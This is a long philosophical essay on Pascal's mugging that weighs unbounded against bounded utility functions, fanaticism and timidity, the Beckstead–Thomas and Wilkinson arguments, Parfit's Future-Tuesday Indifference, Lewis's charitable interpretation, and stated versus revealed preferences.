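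A commenter in another LessWrong discussion of the mugging treated an agent's tolerance for bad odds as one more preference, calling the maximising of expected utility a sane-sounding preference but as arbitrary as any other. Stephen, a commenter under *Pascal's Mugging*, suggested more tentatively that the principle of maximising expected return is "perhaps just a model of rational desire". He argued that it agrees with our intuitions at ordinary probabilities, but that we have few intuitions about tiny ones to compare it with. He thought a rational person might ignore a gamble that nobody could play often enough to have a real prospect of winning.

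If maximising expected utility is only a preference, then neither paying the mugger nor refusing is an error. But Bostrom's mugger gets the wallet because Pascal believes that he is committed to paying. If Pascal merely had an arbitrary preference for maximising expected utility, he could give it up and keep his money. *Why you must maximize expected utility*, a LessWrong post, argues instead that you must have a utility function and maximise its expectation "on pain of stupidity". But its argument rests on von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, which leave Pascal free to have a utility function that does not count happy days.

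Defenders of the agent that pays also say that our discomfort has more to do with us than with the agent. They claim that such agents seem irrational only because they are too alien for us to empathise with. Commenters on *Pascal's Mugging* made similar arguments. One, Tiiba, wrote that paying would make "perfect sense" to a true altruist, and Yudkowsky responded by asking whether anybody would care to mug Tiiba. Another suggested that Yudkowsky thought it wrong to pay "because it feels wrong to you", since human moral sense evolved in games that people played repeatedly over many generations. Giving in is a bad policy in such games, but it might be right for a being that values everyone equally and will meet the mugger only once.

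That may well explain why we recoil, but it doesn't show that deep down we want to pay. As one reply to Tiiba pointed out, even an altruist with a bounded utility function might keep the five dollars. Some creatures could sincerely prefer long shots as a matter of taste, but their existence wouldn't be evidence of what Pascal or Anna prefers.

### Carlsmith on losing predictably

People can sometimes give reasons for preferring long shots, though a mere taste, such as liking carrots, needs none. Carlsmith's *On expected utility, part 2* asks why anybody should accept a gamble that they will predictably lose. Its main example is a choice between saving one life for certain and taking a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000. Carlsmith thinks the gamble is better because the outcome if you win is sometimes worth the risk. He does not try to settle what to do about fanaticism, the willingness to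 give up any sure good for a tiny enough chance of a great enough one. He also notes that the mugging has further complications, including an adversary and a "made-up" probability. But he gives three arguments for taking the 1 per cent chance, and we can test whether each also supports accepting the mugger's offer.

One argument builds a small probability out of larger ones. Suppose you would make both of these trades:

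- Give up saving one person for certain, in return for a coin toss that saves five on heads and nobody on tails.
- Give up saving five people for certain, in return for a coin toss that saves 15 on heads and nobody on tails.

If you would give up saving one person for certain for a coin toss that saves five on heads, and give up saving five for certain for a toss that saves 15, then you should also give up saving one for certain for two tosses that save 15 if both land heads, even though you will lose three times out of four. Once the first coin lands heads, you are in effect choosing between saving five for certain and a toss for 15, and you have already said you would take the toss. Someone who prefers the single toss beforehand but would switch after the first heads can waste money. They will pay a dollar to exchange the double toss for the single one and, if the first coin lands heads,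 another dollar to change back.

Carlsmith then considers seven tosses in a row. If you are always indifferent between saving some number of people and an even chance of saving twice as many, you must be indifferent between saving one person and about a 0.8 per cent chance of saving 128. A 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000 is more likely to succeed and would save more people, so you should prefer it to saving one.

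The chain needs 54 tosses to reach Pascal's odds. If Pascal is indifferent at every step between some number of happy days and an even chance of twice as many, he must be indifferent between one happy day and one chance in 18 quadrillion of 18 quadrillion happy days. The mugger offers him more days at better odds, so he should pay. But at the final toss Pascal would give up 9 quadrillion happy days, about 25 trillion years, for an even chance of twice as many.

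Pascal can decide whether he would accept that toss without imagining any tiny probabilities. If he would accept it, and all the tosses before it, then his reluctance to hand over the wallet conflicts with his own preferences, and he has to give something up. If he would refuse, then a utility function that rises in proportion to the number of days is wrong for him. His answer therefore distinguishes the two readings of carrots and peaches.

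Carlsmith acknowledges that if for every outcome there is another so good that you would prefer an even chance of it to the first for certain, then no probability is too small for you to bet on, given a good enough prize. He calls this "a red flag" and says it is one reason he is interested in bounded utility functions, but he thinks we should still judge the arguments for expected utility on their merits.

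Another of his arguments uses an urn with 100 balls, in which drawing ball 1 saves 1,000 people. It makes no difference whether Bob, one of the 1,000, is saved by ball 1 or ball 2, because the balls are equally likely to be drawn, so we can move his rescue to ball 2. We can move Sally's to ball 3, and carry on until every ball saves ten people. The 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000 becomes a certainty of saving ten, which is better than saving one.

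Bostrom's mugger would have trouble using this argument. Moving one of Pascal's happy days from ball 1 to ball 2 takes it out of an immensely long life and adds it to an ordinary one, where Pascal may value it more. Carlsmith himself describes saving lives as "easy mode" for expected utility, because the value of saving one person plausibly does not depend on what happens to the others.

The remaining argument appeals to what the people in danger would want. Suppose 1,000 people are drowning, and you can either save one of them, picked at random, or take a 1 per cent chance of saving them all. The certain rescue gives each person a 0.1 per cent chance of living and the gamble gives each a 1 per cent chance, so all 1,000 want you to gamble. Carlsmith asks why, if you still choose the certain rescue, you call it "helping people".

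The arguments from the urn and the drowning swimmers both work only if the same people are in danger however the gamble turns out. We can move Bob's rescue to ball 2 only if he also needs rescuing when we draw ball 2. Yudkowsky's 3^^^^3 victims exist only if the mugger has the powers he claims. If he is lying, there are no victims whose rescue we could move or who would want us to pay. And if the five dollars could have saved somebody else, that person would want us to refuse.

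How far this supports premise 3 depends on the case. Carlsmith thinks there is often no right answer about what to prefer. He imagines a gardener who would like to go for a walk but has heard that deer are trampling people's gardens. Expected utility theory doesn't determine how many walks her garden is worth, so she has to decide for herself. In his view, choosing an even chance of one thing over the certainty of another "just is to decide" that the first is at least twice as valuable to you. An agent that pays the mugger would likewise have decided that the prize was worth it.

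But he thinks people who choose to save one life for certain are making a mistake. Their preferences may satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, since their utilities could rise very slowly with the number of lives saved. He criticises them by appealing to their other desire, to help the people in the water. A preference can therefore satisfy the axioms and still be a poor way of getting what the agent cares about.

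### Parfit's Tuesdays

Derek Parfit thought that some preferences are irrational even when they rest on no false belief. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains as most people do, except those that will come on a Tuesday, to which he is indifferent. Parfit called this Future-Tuesday Indifference. The man would rather have an agonizing operation on a Tuesday than a mildly painful one on a Wednesday. He knows that the agony will be just as bad and that he will be the one to feel it, and when Tuesday comes he will hate it as much as anybody would. Parfit argued that this preference is irrational because a pain's coming on a Tuesday is no reason to mind it less.

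If Parfit is right, premise 3 needs at least a stricter notion of consistency, and may be false. A defender of the premise could reply that the man is inconsistent over time. On Monday he would pay to move the operation to Tuesday, and on Tuesday he would pay to call it off, although he has learned nothing new. Pascal need not be inconsistent in this way. He may wish the next morning that he had kept his wallet, but by then he knows the mugger has not come back.

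Sharon Street gave a bolder reply in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She argued that we think Parfit's man is mistaken partly because we have not really imagined him. If we fill in the details of a creature whose whole outlook fits with its indifference to Tuesdays, it seems very unlike us, and we become less sure that it is wrong. People who think that agents with unbounded utility are alien rather than mistaken could say the same about them. But this reply implies that no coherent preference is ever a mistake, however terrible, and many philosophers find that harder to believe than Parfit's view that the man is mistaken.

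Even if Parfit has refuted premise 3, he has not shown that preferring the long shot is a mistake. The man's indifference is arbitrary because the day of the week makes no difference to how much a pain hurts. An agent that multiplies lives by probabilities, by contrast, treats every life and every unit of probability alike. Somebody who refuses to pay is more likely to draw an arbitrary line, if they take one-in-a-billion chances seriously but treat anything below one in a trillion as zero. Parfit opposed such cut-offs in the same book, where he listed ignoring small chances among the mistakes in moral mathematics and held that when the stakes are very high, no chance is too small to consider.

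Someone can heed Parfit's warning by considering a chance without giving it full weight in proportion to the prize, so the warning does not oblige anyone to pay. But a critic who likens paying to the man's indifference to Tuesdays would have to show that the agent is responding to something that is no reason at all, and the possibility of saving 3^^^^3 people is clearly a reason to pay. The disagreement is about how much weight that reason should have when the possibility is so remote.

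### Lewis and the charitable interpreter

David Lewis's work on interpretation suggests a different objection, that we should hesitate to say anybody has such a preference. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), Lewis asked how we could work out what a person believes and wants from only the physical facts about him. The person's behaviour is not enough, because almost any desire fits what he does if we credit him with suitable beliefs.

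The same choice can reflect different combinations of beliefs and values. If Carlsmith's gardener stays at home to guard her garden from deer, she may think there is a 1 per cent chance they will come and value the garden at 150 walks, or she may think there is a 10 per cent chance and value it at 15. Pascal's payment is ambiguous in the same way. He may value 1,000 quadrillion happy days at 1,000 quadrillion times one day and think he has one chance in 10 quadrillion of getting them. Or he may value them at only 10,000 times one day and, whatever he says, believe the chance is one in 1,000. He may also pay just to end the conversation.

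Lewis's answer was that we should interpret people charitably, by looking for beliefs and desires that make sense of what a person does and would be reasonable for someone with his history. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he gave an example of a desire we should be slow to ascribe: to have a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks. Someone born on a Friday who had this desire would behave just like someone who simply wanted a long life. To interpret him charitably, we should assume that he simply wants a long life.

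A charitable interpreter who watched Pascal hand over his wallet would probably decide that he had ordinary desires and had trusted a stranger too much, or that a clever argument had confused him. If so, a utility function that counts all 1,000 quadrillion days in full misdescribes him, even though it correctly predicts that he will pay. The argument for the agent that pays would then fail at premise 2. We would not need to call a preference for the long shot mistaken, because we would have no good reason to think Pascal had one.

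But evidence can outweigh charity. We could replace the mugger with an honest lottery and let Pascal check the odds himself, which would rule out too much trust in a stranger as the explanation for his choice. Suppose he still gave up a happy day for one chance in 10 quadrillion whenever the prize was more than 10 quadrillion days, and refused whenever it was less. Suppose he also took every coin toss in the chain of 54. An interpreter who still insisted that he had ordinary desires could no longer make sense of his choices.

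It is also unclear which utility function the principle of charity favours. The desire in Lewis's example is strange partly because it is so gerrymandered. Wanting to save as many lives as possible, with each life counting the same, is a simple desire that many people would call admirable. A desire that counts the first few billion lives in full and later ones for less and less is more complicated, and requires choosing where the change begins. The simpler desire seems more reasonable to ascribe until we consider the mugging, where it leads the agent to hand over everything it owns.

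We would have to guess less about the preferences of Yudkowsky's AI, since we could read in its code that it multiplies deaths by their probability. With people, we have to rely on what they do and say, and most say they would keep the five dollars.

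## Whether refusing the mugger shows that one's utility is bounded

Most people who would keep the five dollars also believe that saving more lives is always better than saving fewer. Some critics of the mugger's argument think the refusal is better evidence of their preferences than the belief is. Suppose someone rejects every gamble with less than a certain chance of winning, however large the prize. If their preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, the utilities of the prizes must have an upper bound. An unbounded function that implies they should pay would therefore misdescribe their values.

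In a LessWrong discussion, one commenter was happy to bound a utility function to avoid muggers. Another thought there was nothing to fix, since "your preferences were simply bounded all along" and refusing the mugger proves it. If the second commenter is right, adding a bound isn't ad hoc, because it corrects an inaccurate description of the agent's preferences. That commenter also proposed a way to check whether the preferences were bounded.

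### A test for a ceiling and a floor

Start with any two outcomes A and B such that the agent prefers B, and pick an absurdly small probability p. Then look for an outcome C so terrible, and an outcome D so wonderful, that the agent would choose the gamble on D over the gamble on C:

- Gamble on D: D with probability p, and A otherwise
- Gamble on C: C with probability p, and B otherwise

The gamble on D almost always ends in the worse of the two ordinary outcomes, so the only reason to prefer it is the remote possibilities. The agent's utility is unbounded if the search succeeds for every p, and bounded if it fails for even one p, however extreme the outcomes we try.

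To see why, write u(A) for the utility of A, and so on. The agent chooses the gamble on D when

p × u(D) + (1 − p) × u(A) > p × u(C) + (1 − p) × u(B)

which we can rearrange as

u(D) − u(C) > ((1 − p) / p) × (u(B) − u(A))

Suppose B is keeping five dollars, A is losing them, and the search fails when p is one in a million. Then no two outcomes can differ in utility by more than 999,999 times the difference between A and B, so the utility function is bounded above and below. Conversely, if all the agent's utilities lie within some finite range, a small enough p makes the right-hand side larger than that range, and no C and D satisfy the inequality.

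Bostrom's mugger varies only D, the number of happy days offered, and Yudkowsky's varies only C, the number of deaths, so each carries out half of this test.

Refusing the mugger once does not show that Pascal's utility is bounded. If his utility were the square root of the number of happy days, he would refuse the mugger's final offer even though his utility was unbounded. To show a bound, he would have to name a single probability at which he would refuse every prize. This is a much stronger commitment than the continuity axiom requires of everyone, which is to refuse each prize at some probability that may differ from prize to prize. Because the test needs the probability to stay fixed as the prize grows, an honest lottery would test him better than a mugger could.

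### An offer that nobody took up

In a 2011 LessWrong post, a writer used the argument to ask anyone with an unbounded utility function to send money. The writer said they might be a god who would toss a coin until it landed heads and then create a universe for the sender, with at least a certain fixed utility, doubled once for every tail. The writer admitted that this offer was false.

The chance of N tails followed by a head is 1 in 2^(N+1), and the prize is then at least 2^N times the fixed amount, so each value of N adds at least half the fixed amount to the expected utility of sending a dollar. Because N has infinitely many possible values, the total is infinite, even after we multiply it by the tiny chance that the author is a god. The same goes for every further dollar. The author concluded that anybody who understood the post and sent nothing either had bounded utility, was not maximising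 expected utility, or had found a flaw in the argument. Nobody had sent anything by 7 June 2011.

One commenter pointed out that keeping the dollar also has infinite expected utility, since somebody who keeps it may still send it later, so the calculation favours neither choice. The same commenter added that an agent chasing enormous prizes would do better to save its money for a more plausible mugger. Another suggested that the chance that anyone can grant 2^N units of utility might fall as fast as 1 in 4^N, in which case the expected utility is finite and can be tiny. An agent with unbounded utility could have kept its dollar for any of these reasons, so the author's empty account is weak evidence of bounded utility. The first commenter nevertheless agreed that a bounded function usually summarises human behaviour and intuitions better.

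### A ceiling a quadrillion lives away

One bounded utility function assigns n/(n + K) to saving n lives, where K is a fixed number. Saving nobody has a utility of 0, saving K people has a utility of ½, and the utility stays below 1 however many people are saved. Every extra life adds some utility, but a little less than the one before.

Suppose this agent can either save one person for certain, which has a utility of 1/(K + 1), or take a gamble with probability p of saving N people. The gamble's expected utility is p × N/(N + K), which is always less than p because N/(N + K) is less than 1. If p is 1/(K + 1) or lower, the agent refuses the gamble however large N is. If p is higher, the agent takes the gamble when N is large enough.

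Let K be 10^15. The table compares the agent with one that simply counts lives. It shows how many lives each would need a chance of saving before giving up the certain rescue of one person.

| Chance of success | Agent that counts lives | Agent with K = 10^15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | More than 100 | Very slightly more than 100 |
| 1 in a trillion | More than 1 trillion | More than about 1.001 trillion |
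| 1 in 500 trillion | More than 500 trillion | More than about 1,000 trillion |
| 1 in 10 quadrillion | More than 10 quadrillion | No number is enough |

At any odds people meet in ordinary life, the two agents are almost impossible to tell apart. The bounded agent takes Carlsmith's 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people over saving one for certain. It values saving 8 billion people about 7,999,936,000 times as much as saving one. But at Pascal's odds it refuses to pay, whatever the mugger promises.

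*Against Expected Utility* objects that a ceiling on utility also makes an agent refuse excellent bets. Houshalter imagined a utility curve that flattens at around 1,000 lives, so that saving 2,000 people has perhaps 0.001 per cent more utility than saving 1,000. An agent with that curve would rather save 1,000 people for certain than take a 99 per cent chance of saving 2,000. Houshalter called this the opposite of Pascal's mugging, because the agent turns down a reward that is very likely to arrive. On this view, the mistake is trying to solve a problem about probabilities by adjusting the utility function, which doesn't take probabilities into account. A commenter replied that Houshalter had tried "a bound that's way too low".

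We can put a figure on "too low". The agent with utility n/(n + K) prefers a 99 per cent chance of saving 2N people to the certainty of saving N when

0.99 × 2N/(2N + K) > N/(N + K)

which holds as long as N is less than 49K. For the agent to start refusing at 1,000 lives, K must be about 20. Such an agent would also refuse a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people, or any other number, if it could save one person for certain. Hardly anybody has preferences like that. With K at a quadrillion, the refusals begin at 49 quadrillion lives, about six million times the number of people alive today.

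Houshalter did say that the ceiling could be much higher, but raising it only makes the refusals start at larger numbers of lives. No bounded function can avoid them. If an agent always accepted a 99 per cent chance of twice as many lives, its utility would have to rise by at least 1 per cent with every doubling and would eventually pass any ceiling. The two kinds of refusal are also linked in this example. An agent that wants to ignore every chance below one in a million needs a K of about a million, and it then begins to refuse 99 per cent chances at 49 million lives, a death toll that wars and pandemics have reached.

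So the critic was right about Houshalter's example, and Houshalter was right that immunity to muggers has a drawback. Another LessWrong commenter complained that there is no principled way to choose the bound, since an agent with a higher bound would pay more muggers. That would be a serious problem if we were choosing the bound as a defence. But if the function is meant to describe somebody, we have to infer K from the gambles they would take, and different gambles may imply different values of K. Suppose a person refuses every chance below one in a million, but would accept a 99 per cent chance of saving 20 billion people over saving 10 billion for certain. The first preference requires a K of no more than a million, and the second requires 200 million or more. Some other bounded curve might fit both preferences, or the person may have no utility function at all.

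### The devil's 50,000 trades

The commenter's test works only for agents that satisfy all the axioms. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, reached a similar conclusion from much weaker assumptions. They argue that any theory of how good gambles are must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- It is reckless if, for any payoff and any probability above zero, some larger payoff at that probability is better than the first payoff for certain.
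- It is timid if, at some point, no increase in the payoff, however great, can make up for a slight percentage fall in the probability.
- It is non-transitive if its rankings of gambles can break the transitivity axiom.

In their example, you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that has a 99.9 per cent chance of giving you 10 years. You accept, and he keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with a probability of less than one in 10^21, and you die shortly afterwards.

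Each trade seemed worth making, but giving up a certain year of life for the last ticket seems terrible. If each ticket is better than the one before and betterness is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first, and the theory is reckless. To avoid this without giving up transitivity, we have to say that at least one of the trades was bad. The argument doesn't depend on the exact figures. A theory avoids timidity only if, at every stage, a large enough payoff can outweigh some percentage fall in probability, and a long enough chain of such trades will bring the probability as low as we like.

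Carlsmith's chain of coin tosses has the same structure, but his agent risks half its chances at each step, whereas the devil asks for only a thousandth. Someone could reasonably balk at risking half.

Beckstead and Thomas show that an agent who maximises expected utility is reckless about a good exactly when the utility of that good has no upper bound, and timid exactly when it has one. Suppose that the dying person's utility for y more years is y/(y + K), with K again at 10^15. The dying person takes the first 18 trades and refuses the nineteenth. By then they have about a 98.2 per cent chance of 10^18 years of happy life, and they will not give up a thousandth of that chance for ten times as many years. This is timid in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, though many people would think it sensible to stop there.

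Other timid choices are harder to defend. Beckstead and Thomas start with a machine that has a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 people. An engineer alters it so that it will save 10,000 instead, but with a 1 per cent risk of a fault, in which case it will save only 999. This is plainly an improvement. The engineer then makes further alterations, each of which multiplies the main figure by 10 and lowers the number saved after a fault by one, while the risk of a fault stays at 1 per cent. After 1,000 alterations there is a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10^1003 people, and a faulty machine saves nobody. If every alteration was an improvement, a vast enough payoff has made up for the drop in probability from 10 per cent to 9.9, which a timid theory may have to deny. The agent with K at 10^15 accepts the alterations until the machine can save 10^32 people, then refuses the next one. It prefers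 keeping a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving one more person to having a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10^33 people instead of 10^32.

An agent whose utility is unbounded might also refuse the mugger, because it almost ignores outcomes whose probability falls below some threshold. This is an extreme form of timidity. Beckstead and Thomas point out that, near the threshold, such an agent can find it no better to help 10^80 people than to help one, if the chance of helping the one is a few trillionths of a per cent greater.

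Recklessness has problems as well. If an agent prefers a tiny chance of some vast but finite life to any ordinary life, it must also prefer the same tiny chance of an infinite life. A reckless agent can reject a bet on any particular finite prize if evidence lowers the odds enough, but it can reject a bet on an infinite prize only if it is certain the bet will fail. Recklessness also creates formal difficulties for gambles with infinitely many possible prizes. Beckstead and Thomas describe the problems on both sides without choosing a side.

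### Distant galaxies and the Indus Valley

Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) compares spending $2,000 on bednets, which will prevent one death from malaria, with spending it on research into computing with an exotic form of matter. The research has some tiny chance, perhaps one in 10^100, of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. Wilkinson's intuition is that we should buy the bednets, but he argues that we should nevertheless accept Fanaticism, the principle that a large enough finite prize justifies a bet however small the chance of winning. He first gives a version of Beckstead's chain of trades, but grants that people may think rejecting it "a small price to pay". His main case rests on what opponents of Fanaticism must say about events that nobody can affect.

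To see the difficulty, suppose the bounded agent cares how many lives go well anywhere, not just how many it saves itself. If M lives have already gone well elsewhere, it chooses between gambles as if K were larger by M. With K at a quadrillion and no lives elsewhere to count, it refuses every promise at Pascal's odds. Then astronomers report that 10^17 people once lived happily in another galaxy. The probability below which it refuses everything drops from about one in a quadrillion to about one in 101 quadrillion. It will now give up the certain rescue of one person for a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of saving 12 quadrillion, even though it has learned nothing about the mugger or his victims.

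Philosophers call this an Egyptology objection, after an older complaint against theories on which one would need to study ancient Egypt before deciding whether to have a child. Beckstead and Thomas add that this dependence on past lives leads bounded agents to favour long shots too. They imagine a utopia whose historians cannot quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a horrible past. Suppose the conspiracy theory has a one in a thousand chance of being true, and that 10^18 lives have gone well if it is false but hardly any have if it is true. The bounded agent would then rather save one person if the theory is true than 900 people if it is false, because it values an extra life much more when few lives have gone well.

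Some utility functions with a ceiling don't make choices depend on distant lives in this way. If the utility of n lives is 1 − 2^(−n/K), lives that have already gone well elsewhere shrink all further gains by the same proportion, so choices between gambles don't change. But this function has no floor, and each additional loss counts for more than the last, so Yudkowsky's mugger could easily exploit the agent. If a function has both a ceiling and a floor, at least some choices must depend on the lives in the distant galaxy.

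Wilkinson has a further argument against anyone who rejects Fanaticism but insists that known facts about remote events make no difference. Suppose that such a person thinks a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of saving people is never better than saving one person for certain, however many people might be saved. Suppose also that they are very unsure how well life went in the Bronze Age Indus Valley, about which archaeologists still have much to learn. The total value of the world depends both on what happened there and on what the person does now.

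Saving one person for certain lifts that total to a given target only if the past fell short of the target by one life or less. The long shot succeeds only one time in 10 quadrillion, but when it does, it lifts the total to the target if the past fell short by any amount that the prize would cover. If the uncertainty about the past is spread widely enough and the prize is large enough, the long shot has a better chance of reaching each possible target. Wilkinson relies on stochastic dominance, a principle which implies that an option with a better chance of reaching each target is the better option. So the person must prefer the long shot.

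But they could also study the Indus Valley. Once they knew exactly how well life went there, they would no longer think the long shot was better, because known facts about remote events don't affect their preferences. So they must prefer the long shot today while being certain that further research would change their minds, whatever they found. Wilkinson finds this far more absurd than Fanaticism.

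Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that the principle behind this argument is inconsistent with Fanaticism itself. The principle is, roughly, that if you would reach the same verdict whatever you learned, you should reach it now. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless agent can prefer a gamble with infinitely many finite prizes to every one of those prizes. If the agent has tickets for two separate plays of such a gamble, it would rather have the first ticket, still unplayed, than whatever prize the second turns out to yield. The principle then implies that the agent should prefer the first ticket before the second is played, although the two tickets are exactly alike.

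Russell finds that a restricted version of the principle can still support Fanaticism, given stronger assumptions elsewhere, but concludes that all the consistent views are "very strange". That weakens Wilkinson's argument about the Indus Valley but does not affect the bounded agent's problem with the distant galaxy. The Indus Valley argument does not apply to the agent with utility n/(n + K), since known facts about remote events do make a difference to that agent.

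### Looking for the ceiling in imagination

The arguments so far infer an upper bound on utility from gambles that people refuse. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a LessWrong post of October 2025, looks for a bound more directly. It begins with a proof by the philosopher Vann McGee that certain infinite series of bets exploit agents with unbounded utility, but concedes that nobody has time to make infinitely many bets. It then describes an attempt to imagine an ideal world, in which each improvement seems to add less than the one before, as though the world were approaching an optimum. Someone who cared only about the number of paper clips would not find these diminishing gains, because they could always make the world substantially better by adding more paper clips.

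This evidence does not depend on the mugging case. One commenter found it the most persuasive part of the post, and the author agreed that it might have been better to put it first. But it does not establish that utility is bounded, because improvements can keep shrinking forever while their total grows without limit. We may also struggle to imagine anything better because our imagination is limited. The same commenter wondered whether the sense of an optimum merely reflects how quickly people get used to pleasures, and whether it would survive when we imagine worlds getting worse.

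Another commenter asked where the ceiling was supposed to be, since one low enough to affect practical decisions seems to make the agent insensitive to how many people are at stake, and one so high that it takes arrow notation to write makes no practical difference. The author replied that it was very far up, above anything they hoped for from a good future with superintelligent AI, though not wildly higher. The example with K at a quadrillion supports the author. The gap between 8 billion lives and 3^^^^3 is vast, and a ceiling within it changes almost nothing about ordinary rescues while still letting the agent refuse a mugger whose promised payoff is improbable enough.

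The same commenter also warned of "utility death", in which an agent close to its maximum utility would care less and less about each new thing, until it was too jaded to care at all. But an agent at 0.999 out of 1 still prefers every improvement to no improvement, and if all its remaining gains have shrunk by the same factor, it will choose between them just as it did before. Nearing the maximum instead changes how willing it is to gamble with what it has.

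A bound on utility also has to cover everything the agent cares about. The author had argued in an earlier post that utility grows more slowly than the number of happy people, and credits the commenter mhampton with noticing that if promising more copies of Alice failed, a mugger could promise to make one Alice happier and happier. Bostrom's mugger similarly switched from offering livres to offering days of life.

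### Wrong, or only uncomfortable

The agent with utility n/(n + K) has some odd preferences, but they satisfy all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so a money pump would not work on it. If its preferences are wrong, it must be because they fail to match something outside them.

Wilkinson thinks bounded utilities fail to match moral value. He is asking which option is morally better, and he assumes that an outcome's value is the total of all the value in it. He finds it incoherent for extra units of moral value to be worth less and less, so he expects the ranking of two gambles to stay the same when all their payoffs are multiplied by the same number. An agent with bounded utility breaks this rule when it prefers a 99 per cent chance of saving two people to the certainty of saving one, but refuses the same bet at the scale of 100 quadrillion lives. This is a serious objection for anyone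 who shares Wilkinson's assumption and wants their choices to follow moral value.

The dependence on remote events is a much less serious problem for Pascal, who is deciding what to do with his own money and happy days. Wilkinson grants that somebody comparing gambles for their own sake may reasonably care about how their one life actually goes. Beckstead and Thomas likewise allow that the dependence may matter less when a person's own good is concerned. If Pascal has already lived for a quadrillion happy days, it is hardly absurd for that to affect what he will risk for more.

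Intuition is weaker evidence here than either side would like. Wilkinson cites experiments in which people handled small probabilities badly. Jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. Many respondents thought an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. He concludes that we should put little trust in our aversion to long shots. By the same standard, our aversion to an agent that is indifferent between saving 10^32 people and saving 10^33 also deserves little trust, since nobody has practice caring about such numbers.

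The experiments also count against treating a refusal as proof that utility is bounded. If somebody ignored every 1 per cent chance because of the shape of their utility function, then on the formula n/(n + K) their K could be at most 99. They would then prefer saving 5,000 people for certain to a 99 per cent chance of saving 10,000. Almost nobody who ignores a 1 per cent risk would say that, so their refusals must have some other cause, such as treating small probabilities as zero. A refusal at one in 10 quadrillion might have the same cause.

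The devil's tickets can separate these cases because the trades involve small changes to large probabilities, which people handle more easily. If someone takes 18 trades, turns down the nineteenth, and is content with that choice after seeing what they gave up, they are behaving as a person with bounded utility would. But someone who would take every trade in turn, yet never exchange a guaranteed year of life for the last ticket, has circular preferences, which no utility function, bounded or unbounded, can describe.

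## Stated, revealed and considered preferences

Someone who accepts every trade the devil offers, but would never swap a certain year of life for the last ticket, has to give up at least one of these preferences to be consistent. To decide which to give up, they need to know which preferences best reflect what they want. What they say, what they do and what they would think after reflection may support different answers.

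Suppose Ruth says that every life counts equally, and that when she can't be sure of saving people, she chooses the option with the highest expected number of lives saved. Yudkowsky's mugger threatens to kill 3^^^^3 people unless she gives him five dollars, and she walks on. A friend points out that, by her own principle, even a minute chance that he was telling the truth should have been enough reason to pay. After thinking about it for a week, Ruth still can't decide whether to drop the principle or regret keeping the money.

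Her stated preference, which she endorses as a principle, is for whatever saves the most lives in expectation. Her revealed preference, which we infer from what she chose, is for keeping the five dollars. Her considered preference is the one she would keep after informed reflection, and she doesn't yet know what it is.

In a more familiar case from Stafford's *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, a man insists that he loves composers and concertos, but his Spotify account shows that he played Taylor Swift for 847 hours last year. Most of us would believe the account. Ruth's case is harder, because she has refused only one mugger and may have followed her principle through years of donations to charity. If her utility function should represent what she says, one that counts lives describes her correctly and she failed to act on it, but if it should represent what she did, that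 function misdescribes her.

### From Samuelson to Thoma

Economists have usually trusted what people choose over what they say. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) traces the idea to a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson, who wanted to rid economics of utility because most of his colleagues thought nobody could measure it. Samuelson hoped to derive the whole theory of consumer demand from restrictions on what people buy. For example, a shopper who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another should not later buy the second when they could have afforded the first. Hendrik Houthakker completed the derivation in 1950 by adding further restrictions, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of choices. Economists now use functions of this kind to predict what people will choose in new situations.

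Economists can use choices as data without taking a view on what preferences are, but some hold that a preference is just a pattern in a person's choices. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* calls this view behaviourism and contrasts it with mentalism, the view that preferences are as real as electrons, though we cannot observe them directly. A behaviourist would treat Ruth's principle as just something she says and conclude from her refusal that she prefers refusing, so a utility function that ranks paying first is wrong about her.

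In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen criticised economists for giving each person a single preference ordering and expecting it to represent the person's interests, welfare, opinions about what should be done, and actual behaviour. He concluded that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool" (quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). Sen also distinguished sympathy from commitment. If hearing that others are being tortured makes you feel sick, you act from sympathy when you try to stop it, and you will feel better if you succeed. If it doesn't make you feel any worse, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, you act from commitment. Acting from commitment may leave you worse off, so we can't infer your welfare from your choices.

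Sen also proposed ranking the rankings themselves. Ruth might rank the options one way by her own interests and another way by the number of lives at stake, and think it better to act on the second ranking. Her refusal would then show which ranking she acted on that day, but not which one she thinks she should act on.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman rejects both behaviourism and Sen's division of preference into several kinds. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2024) argues that economists need only one concept of preference, a ranking of the alternatives by everything the person finds relevant, including moral commitments. This ranking is a state of mind that combines with beliefs to produce a choice. It need not be well informed or carefully thought out, and the person may abandon it after thinking harder. If Hausman is right, Ruth did prefer to keep her money, assuming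 she understood her options, and she may later come to prefer handing it over.

Hausman's main objection to behaviourism is that we cannot infer a preference from a choice without knowing what the person believed. He borrows an example from Francesco Guala, in which Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best, but Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio and wrongly thinks it is closed. The two men make the same choice and have opposite preferences. Beck also objects that economists often explain a choice by citing a preference, and that this explanation is empty if the preference simply is the choice.

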